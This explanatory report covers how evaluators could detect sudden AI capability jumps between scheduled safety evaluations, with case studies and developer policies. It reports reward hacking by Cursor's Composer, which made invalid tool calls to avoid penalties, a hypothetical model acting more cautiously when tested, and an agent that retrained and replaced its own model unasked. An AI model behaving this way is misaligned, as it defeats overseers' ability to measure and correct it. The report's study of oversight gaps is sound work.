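# Detecting sudden capability jumps between scheduled AI evaluations

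## What is a capability jump, and how can scheduled evaluations miss it?

A capability jump is an abrupt rise in what an AI system can do, large compared with both the system's recent trend and the noise in its test scores. AI developers and government institutes test models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a biological weapon, but mostly at set points, especially before a release. Each test describes the system only as it was that day, so if the system can change afterwards, a dangerous ability may appear weeks or months before anyone tests for it again. To detect jumps sooner, evaluators can run inexpensive tests frequently between scheduled evaluations and use a statistical procedure that raises an alarm when the scores depart from what earlier results would predict. Many of these procedures come from industrial quality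 control, where engineers have used them since the 1950s to detect when a machine has gone out of adjustment.

### Capabilities and the ways they change

Capability here means what a system can do when someone has set it up and prompted it to perform as well as it can, as distinct from what it tends to do. A model that refuses to write malicious software may still be able to write it, and if it stops refusing, its capability has not changed.

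A scheduled evaluation is a full test of a fixed version of a system, run at a set time or before release. Much of the work is elicitation, which means getting the system to show its full capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes what this involves. METR is a research nonprofit whose best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent has an even chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert would need. Staff first connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs its loop of actions, and adjust the setup on a small development set of tasks until failures no longer have trivial causes. They then launch six runs on each task of a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and the team checks whether the model had enough tokens (the units of text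 that a model reads and writes) to finish. In theory the runs need about a day, but in practice the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

To call a result surprising, an evaluator needs a baseline, which is the score or trend in scores expected if nothing unusual has happened. Suppose a system's scores follow a straight-line baseline, a + bt, plus random noise, where t is time. If a jump of size J occurs, later scores follow a + J + bt, with the same slope as before. In a trend break, the slope b changes, and the scores leave the old line gradually. In slow drift, there is no single moment of change. Many small changes, each too slight to stand out from the noise, together move the system away from the state in which evaluators tested it.

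Whether a rise looks like a jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizon of a steadily improving system would rise quickly through this range and seem to jump. Researchers disagree about how often real capabilities rise abruptly, and part of the disagreement is about measurement artefacts like this one.

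### Why a test result expires

For most language models, the developer first trains the model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer then freezes the weights, evaluates the model and deploys it. Conversations with users don't change the weights. To change them, the developer trains a new version and evaluates it.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 blog post from the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that safety evaluations rely on the model staying fixed after testing. An evaluator tests a model M and writes a report about it, which is useful because users get the same model. In a continually learning system, the weights change during use, so users get M′, then M″ and so on, and the report no longer describes the model they are using.

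The post illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot passes its tests and goes into service. Over the next six months, it may learn exploitation techniques from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons. It may also refuse less, because users who push back on a refusal usually have a good reason and the learning process favours satisfied users. Or it may become more cautious in exchanges that resemble a test. Only learning exploitation techniques is a change in capability. Refusing less is a change in tendency, though someone who relied on the original safety report may not care much about the distinction. Greater caution during tests makes the test results less reliable.

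CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the post contains no measurements. A real system could learn from its users for months without gaining any dangerous capabilities. The argument is stronger as a claim about evidence. Once a system's weights have changed, an old test result is evidence about the current system only to the extent that someone can put a limit on how much has changed.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists four possible responses:

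- **Drift bounds** would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state, with automatic re-evaluation if it strays too far.
- **Update logging** would oblige developers to record what a model learned in use, so that investigators could later reconstruct how its behaviour changed.
- **Compartmentalisation** would separate the stable components that carry safety behaviour from the components that learn.
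- **Continuous certification** would replace one-time approval with ongoing monitoring, and regulators would see the model's behaviour in real time.

The post concedes that none of these is fully developed. Drift bounds come closest to change detection, but they depend entirely on the choice of distance, which the post leaves open. Distance between weights would be a poor choice, since two quite different sets of weights can perform alike, while a little extra training can bring out an ability that earlier tests missed. Logs mainly help after the fact. Continuous certification needs a measurement that is practical to repeat, and a system that learns from use may also learn from the repeated tests. The post places some hope in interpretability, the study of a model's internal mechanisms. An automated check on every batch of updates could test whether the features behind refusals are still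 in place, but tools that can do this on a changing model are not yet mature.

### A new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has built a commercial update loop that resembles CodeBot's. Its forerunner was Tab, a model that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, which gave the company a large record of the suggestions users accept and reject. They used this record for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make actions with high rewards more likely.

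In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its reward by showing a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%. The method works properly only on data from the version being trained, so Cursor had to get each new checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, to users quickly. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. By the same account, most other providers gave users a new model only every few months.

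The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the increase in acceptance rate came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. This improves the product but is weak evidence about the model's capabilities.

Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks, takes the method further. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out a cycle that takes about five hours:

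1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint.
2. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into reward signals.
3. The training system calculates an adjustment to all the model's weights and applies it.
4. Cursor runs the updated model through a set of evaluations, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
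5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which compare outcomes between groups of users given different versions. The share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest and don't suggest a jump. But these metrics measure satisfaction in ordinary use, where nobody is trying to elicit the model's full abilities, so they could stay nearly flat while some specialised ability rose.

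The tests in step 4 can stop only updates that make the model worse. A checkpoint that suddenly solved far more problems than its predecessor would pass, because a higher score counts as a good result. The cycle that Jackson and colleagues describe has no step that would send such a checkpoint for a fuller examination.

Live training also changed Composer in ways that its designers had not intended. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. At another point it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. The rate of edits began to fall steeply, which Cursor noticed because it was monitoring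 the rate over time, and it corrected the reward. Neither episode made Composer more capable.

Composer also differs from CodeBot in that its weights change in discrete steps. Each step includes a short freeze and a short test, so a monitor always has a definite version to examine.

According to the Oxford post in January, continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, the most capable ones, and was probably still a long way off. In October, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, still described deployed language models as largely static. But Cursor now belongs to a frontier developer. On 14 August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, had completed its purchase of the company. The two were already working together, and Moon (2026) covered the first result in July in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5,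 its first built with Cursor's help*. By 30 November, Cursor had become Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. It is unclear whether SpaceX updates Grok's own weights from live use. The August announcement describes stronger models and more computing power but does not mention the practice.

Even a model with frozen weights can gain abilities. Chen and colleagues divide an agent's changeable state into the model's parameters, its memory, its tools and skills, and the workflows that connect them, and a change in any of these can alter later behaviour. The Oxford post separates memory and document retrieval from continual learning because an operator can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That difference is important for repair but matters much less for detection, because a saved procedure that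 lets an agent finish a task it used to fail raises the capability of the whole system. More computation per task can have the same effect, which is why METR checks the token budget before it accepts a score. Agents have even retrained models without being asked. In Irregular's September 2026 study, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent told to fix an application's wrong answers retrained and replaced the model that powered both the application and the agent.

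### How long a jump can go unseen

Developers test at different intervals, so this example assumes six months. If a jump is equally likely to happen at any time between two tests, the wait until the next test averages three months and is at most six. If tests are T apart and each takes L to complete, the delay from the jump to the test result averages T/2 + L and is at most T + L. With six months between tests and an evaluation that takes two weeks, as METR's can, the average delay is about three and a half months.

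This calculation assumes that the test will reveal the jump, but poor elicitation can hide it. It also assumes that jumps occur independently of the testing schedule. That is too pessimistic for frozen models, because the largest changes tend to come with new versions, which developers usually test before release. The assumption is more realistic when the weights change several times a day, or when users keep adding tools and memory to a model that passed its tests long ago.

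Ordinary progress continues between evaluations. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, puts the doubling time of the time horizon at 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months, which would raise it from 27 hours to roughly 86 without any jump.

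| Time between tests | Average wait | Longest wait | Checkpoints, at one every five hours | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 1 month | about 150 | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 6 weeks | 3 months | about 440 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | about 880 | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | about 1,750 | 10 times |

The growth figures describe the frontier as a whole, as new models replace old ones. A single frozen model does not improve at this rate, and nobody has shown that a continually learning one does. The growth factor also depends on the period used to estimate it. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 130.8 days from models released since 2023, which gives a six-month factor of 2.6. Uncertainty in the human completion times had a small effect on the doubling times, which moved by less than 10% in every variation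 of the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). An error of 10% in the 3.6-month figure would put the six-month factor between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that moves every horizon by the same factor does not change the ratio between two results, so it is a bigger problem for checking whether a system has crossed a fixed danger line than for detecting a change.

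With growth this fast, two results six months apart are hard to interpret. Suppose the second horizon is 6.4 times as long as the first. Either a sudden doubling on top of the usual trend or a trend break at the start of the period, with a new doubling time of about 2.2 months, could explain the increase. Telling them apart requires measurements taken between the two evaluations. Running the full evaluation more often helps only up to a point, because a test that lasts one to two weeks spans 34 to 67 of Composer's five-hour cycles. By the time the results arrive, users have long been using a later version.

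## Do AI capabilities really rise in jumps?

If capabilities always rose smoothly, evaluators could usually predict the results of one scheduled evaluation from earlier ones. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether capabilities rise smoothly or in jumps. They first compared small models with large ones, and have since turned to changes within a single training run, which is closer to how a continually learning system develops.

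### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that its architecture was the cause, but Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM later beat chance with a similar architecture. These models are long out of date, but the episode still matters because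 the failure of the largest model available was poor evidence about the next one.

A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of the jumps to how answers were scored. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics that give no credit for nearly right answers. Exact string match requires the whole answer to be right, and multiple-choice grade requires the model to assign the correct option the highest probability.

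A short calculation illustrates their argument. If an answer takes L steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^L. With 30 steps, raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 increases that chance from about 4% to 74%, while the average number of correct steps only increases from 27 to 29.7.

| Accuracy per step | Average correct steps out of 30 | Fully correct answers | At least one fully correct answer in 20 attempts |
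|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 24 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 27 | 4% | 58% |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 21% | 99% |
| 0.975 | 29.25 | 47% | over 99% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% | over 99% |

A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At 0.80 accuracy per step, a model would get every question wrong on a 100-question test about 88% of the time, and an evaluator might conclude that it lacked the ability. Progress also takes longer to notice when answers are long. According to *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), if the error on each part of an answer shrinks in proportion to scale^−α, an answer with k parts needs about k^(1/α) times the scale of a one-part answer to pass the same threshold. For 30 parts and α = 1, it needs about 30 times the scale.

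Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct an answer, instead of exact accuracy, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance on exact accuracy. They also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough metric.

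Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could make gradual progress look like emergence. They thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. The multiple-choice result partly answers this objection, because the multiple-choice metric also has a sharp threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities appeared to be artefacts, and said they had not shown that language models cannot have such abilities.

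### Which curve matters for risk

A jump that is an artefact of the metric can still be dangerous, because real tasks are often all-or-nothing. An attack on a computer network that completes 29 of its 30 steps has usually failed, so the rate of full success is what matters to the network's defenders. If that rate climbs from 4% to 74% between two evaluations, the danger has risen abruptly, even if accuracy per step improved smoothly.

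The number of attempts also matters. Someone who can try 20 times and easily recognise success, as with software exploits, succeeds more often than not when the success rate per step is 0.90. The curve still rises steeply, but earlier, between 0.80 and 0.90, where a test that counts single attempts shows almost no successes.

The calculation is only a rough guide to agents, because steps are not really independent and an agent that notices its mistakes can recover from them. Accuracy per step is still the better early signal, since it changes while the success rate on full tasks is close to zero.

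### The same training, different results

Newer experiments have found jumps that remain under continuous metrics. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the models formed two clusters, one that had mostly learned to add the longer numbers and one that had not.

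Most earlier studies trained one model per size. If two consecutive models happen to come from different clusters, the curve between them jumps, and if they come from the same cluster it looks smooth. The share of successful runs meanwhile grew gradually with size, apart from a minimum size below which no run succeeded. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. (Loss measures how little probability a model gave to the correct token, so lower is better.)

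They found something similar in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its last layers 80 times and retraining it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most runs scored near zero. At 10% the runs split into two clusters, and above 20% all 80 scored roughly at the level of random guessing or better. The clusters differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format at all. Learning the format would count as a jump in the test score, but evaluators would want to know whether better elicitation could have removed that jump.

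*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked performance within training runs. It used Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing varied from seed to seed. Larger models usually jumped earlier, and some of the smallest never did.

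To find the cause, the researchers examined attention heads, the components of a transformer (the standard design for language models) that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, a result that a scoring rule cannot produce. However, each task required predicting only a single token, and Pythia's checkpoints late in training are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so "abrupt" here means within about 0.7% of the run.

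Seeds don't always make so much difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, cites work from 2025 in which capabilities generally appeared at similar stages across runs, though a few runs differed substantially. Because such outliers are possible, a forecast based on one copy of a continually learning system is an unreliable guide to when another copy will gain an ability.

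### Abrupt transitions inside a training run

The most dramatic example is grokking, in which a model first memorises its training data and learns the general rule much later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, and tested it on the other half. The model answered the training equations almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the unseen equations barely moved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. Someone tracking only training accuracy would have thought that learning had finished within the first 1,000 steps.

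Internal measurements show a less abrupt process. Barez and colleagues recount how later researchers worked out the algorithm inside a grokked network, then traced its formation back through the saved checkpoints. The mechanism had been growing gradually throughout the long plateau, before test accuracy began to rise. An internal monitor might therefore give earlier warning, but in nearly all such demonstrations, including this one, researchers had to study the finished mechanism first.

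It is less clear how much grokking happens in large language models, which usually see each piece of training data about once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and reported that grokking happened separately for different groups of data. Each group reached a stable low loss at a different time, and accuracy on related test questions rose later, after a delay that also varied. Training loss could not be used to track these gains. But the study grouped test questions by the checkpoint at which the model's answers became consistently correct, so some of the sharpness in the curves comes from the grouping, and ten checkpoints are too few to show how fast a change was. The evidence for a delay between memorising and generalising is therefore stronger than the evidence that the change was sudden.

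Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns, provide stronger evidence from ordinary language-model training. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, and A appears again, they raise the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a model benefits from a longer context by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. The benefit was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) for about the first 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by e^0.4, or about 1.5.

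Induction heads formed in the same window. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the heads could form more easily, the improvement appeared with them in one-layer models, which otherwise never showed it, and both came earlier in deeper ones. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational and sometimes came from only 15 checkpoints. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) later confirmed the link in a very small model, where loss fell because the induction head formed.

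Even this transition, which affected predictions across all kinds of text, appeared in the total loss only as a small bump. A narrower skill would leave no visible trace there. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation. In their model, knowledge consists of discrete skills, or quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not. Skills differ in how often they are useful, and the k-th most common one helps on a share of the data proportional to k^−(α+1). If a network learns them in order of frequency, then after n skills its average loss is

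L = a + c·n^−α,

where a is the loss that would remain if it knew every skill and c is a constant. The average falls along a smooth curve although every skill arrives at once, because each new skill affects a smaller part of the data than the last.

The researchers built a dataset of 500 subtasks with these frequencies, setting α to 0.4. Each subtask was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The networks learned the subtasks abruptly and at different times, while total loss fell smoothly. By their formula, the 100th most common subtask makes up about 0.05% of the data, so a network could go from chance accuracy to a perfect score on it with hardly any change in total loss.

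Real text fits the model less neatly. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes and found that the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several. They suggest that predicting most tokens draws on many skills, though the result would also fit if many skills were not discrete at all. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra have since grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways during training, and found frequent breakthroughs beneath a smooth loss curve (*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, 2025). *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cautions that a sudden gain on a task may still come from several partial acquisitions instead of one new skill.

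Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, since researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations. That seems right, though the clearest cases involve small models and simple skills. A dangerous capability usually needs many skills together, so partial progress towards it may look gradual, but the complete task may still become possible quite suddenly when a model learns the last missing skill.

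### Claude Mythos Preview

The best recent candidate for a jump between releases is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

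Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Finding unknown flaws is a separate ability, and the evidence on it was less clear. At 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws lay more in a lower rate of false positives and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

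*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges (self-contained hacking puzzles) and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In one simulation, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. A moderate gain in reliability per step could produce this pattern, as in the 30-step example, but so could a new skill. Ten failures are also weak evidence that the other models couldn't complete the attack, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

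The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, did not regard the model as a trend break once he allowed for its greater size and the time that had passed, though he considered the renewed ability to build larger models effectively a trend break. Size may well explain the gain, but people who have to patch their software face the same gain whatever the explanation, because they experience progress in calendar time. In exploit development, the evidence supports a jump of uncertain size, since even the low end of the interval is three months above trend. One release is not enough to tell whether the slope has also changed.

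The jump was also easy to miss. Some evaluators had tested an early internal checkpoint that was very close to GPT-5.5, but the April version was much stronger. Many of the benchmarks first used for the comparison were nearly saturated, meaning the models already scored close to the maximum. The gap became clear only with newer, harder tests.

### Choosing what a detector watches

A detector that compares scores with a straight-line baseline works best on a scale where ordinary progress is roughly straight. In the 30-step example, suppose the error rate per step halves at regular intervals, from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%. The rate of completing all 30 steps then rises from 0.1% to 4%, 21% and 47%, so a detector that extrapolated the early scores would raise an alarm although nothing unusual had happened. On a logarithmic scale, the error rate per step follows a straight line, and a true jump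 stands out. Evaluators can use past results to check which scale brings ordinary progress closest to a straight line.

They should also record full success, because it is closer to the harm they want to prevent. A steep rise in full success may justify a response even when the score per step is exactly on trend. Many tasks have no natural steps to count, and the probability of a reference answer is a poor substitute for a score per step when there are many good solutions. In those cases, it helps to use test items with a wide range of difficulty, since some will be neither far too hard nor too easy for the model. If an alarm goes off, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests how to examine it. A claim of emergence is stronger if it survives a change of metric, of prompt and of the subset of data, and stronger still if researchers can identify a mechanism behind it.

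Averages can hide a jump in one skill. Suppose a probe set, a collection of test items small enough to run often, covers 50 skills with 20 items each, and a system gets about half the items right. If its success rate on one skill rises from 10% to 90%, the overall average rises by only 1.6 percentage points, about the standard error of a score on 1,000 items. The score for that skill rises by 80 points, roughly twelve times its standard error. If instead every skill improves by 5 points, the change is about half a standard error on a typical single skill and about three standard errors on the average. A detector that tracks only the average or only the skill scores will miss one of these changes. Tracking the average and all 50 skill scores creates more opportunities for false alarms, so each score needs a stricter threshold.

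## How often are frontier models evaluated now, and what triggers an extra evaluation?

As of late 2026, the leading developers test a frontier model most thoroughly just before release. After that, they usually run an extra evaluation only if someone at the company decides that the model has become significantly more capable. Developers also have a few scheduled duties, but most of these require a report, and the developer chooses which tests to run for it.

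### The early numerical triggers

The first safety policies tied tests to effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of training methods. A developer that uses three times the computing power, with methods three times as efficient, raises effective compute ninefold. In September 2023, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy called for an evaluation at every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training after the main run). OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, published that December, called for one at every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for one at every sixfold increase and one for every three months of fine-tuning progress.

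Such triggers need a safety buffer, because a model that passes one test must not become dangerous before the next. Anthropic at first wanted a sixfold buffer in effective compute, but dropped the figure in October 2024 because nobody could predict with confidence how large a buffer a model needed. Anthropic (2026) writes in its history of the policy that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. The company thought the risk was minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but that reasoning fails when capabilities jump.

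Under the three-month interval, Anthropic once finished its evaluations three days late and said the delay had improved their quality. It then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

These policies no longer include either kind of numerical trigger. OpenAI and Google DeepMind removed their multiples in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its own when it completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes Anthropic's main replacement, a Risk Report every three to six months.

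### What each developer does now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has two kinds of trigger, the first of which is a regular schedule. Each Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model, and some internal ones, as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. If the next report is published six months after the last, a change just after that date could go unreported for about seven months.

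The second kind can shorten the wait. Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or from misalignment (the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The 30 days start at that determination, even if the capability appeared much earlier.

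OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, divides capability testing into scalable evaluations and deep dives. Scalable evaluations are automated tests that can run often, each with an indicator score that suggests a model may have reached a dangerous level. Deep dives use more expensive evidence, such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. When a model passes an indicator score, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, can conclude that it has reached the level or ask for a deep dive. This is close to a cheap monitor followed by a confirmatory evaluation, but the framework does not specify how often the automated tests must run.

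OpenAI similarly gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations after warning in August 2026 that its model Astra might reach Critical, the highest level in its framework, for cybersecurity. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach that level. OpenAI was already revising the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

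In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages for a model: research in an isolated environment, internal deployment to staff, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before each move to wider use. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). Before employees can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of real work with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Before external release, OpenAI runs more evaluations, and outsiders test the most capable models.

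These reviews depend on who will use a model next, so a model that keeps improving while its users stay the same would not get another review. However, OpenAI also monitors internal use closely. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access and built new evaluations. But these failures were unwanted actions, which are easier to notice in ordinary use than an ability that nobody has asked the model to show.

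The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) relies on early warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold set low enough to flag a model before it can reach a dangerous level between tests. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and tests are six months apart, the alert for a danger level of 100 hours would have to be set at about 31 hours. A sudden jump could still take a model from below the alert threshold to past the danger level. The framework allows for more frequent tests, or a different threshold, if models improve faster than the buffer assumes.

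| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and during training | No fixed testing point in the policy | No fixed interval for automated tests | No fixed interval for early warning tests |
| Before internal use | Internal review; public analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk | Safety review, including alignment and monitoring tests | Safety case for large-scale use once a model reaches certain levels |
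| Before release | Tests for the system card; added risk analysis if significantly more capable | Second safety review with more evaluations | Full risk assessment of a new frontier model |
| After release | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | New assessment if an update brings an unexpectedly large gain | New assessment if a version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better |

The biggest gap in evaluation is during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes, as an early guideline, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI has also proposed industry-wide thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity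 takes little compute to measure and is hard to saturate, but it is calculated from average loss, which barely changes when a model acquires a single narrow skill. The proposal does not specify the thresholds.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to requiring measurement between releases. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life. Each company chooses and justifies its own trigger points, which can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute, or the tools available to the model. If the results are worrying, the company must assess the model more deeply.

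The Code also requires a new full assessment when a developer has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include further training, new tools and more computation per task, so the requirement covers capability gains that occur without changes to the model's weights. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must complete the assessment before users get the new version.

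A company must send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. The company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its legal duties alongside the Preparedness Framework. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's version of the six-month rule is a commitment to reassess whether the reports need updating.

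California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers more freedom. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. When it deploys a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks. The developer defines what counts as substantial in its own framework. It also sends the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a rise in capability does not by itself count as an incident.

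California requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so a precise trigger in a framework becomes a legal duty. This strengthens good triggers, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

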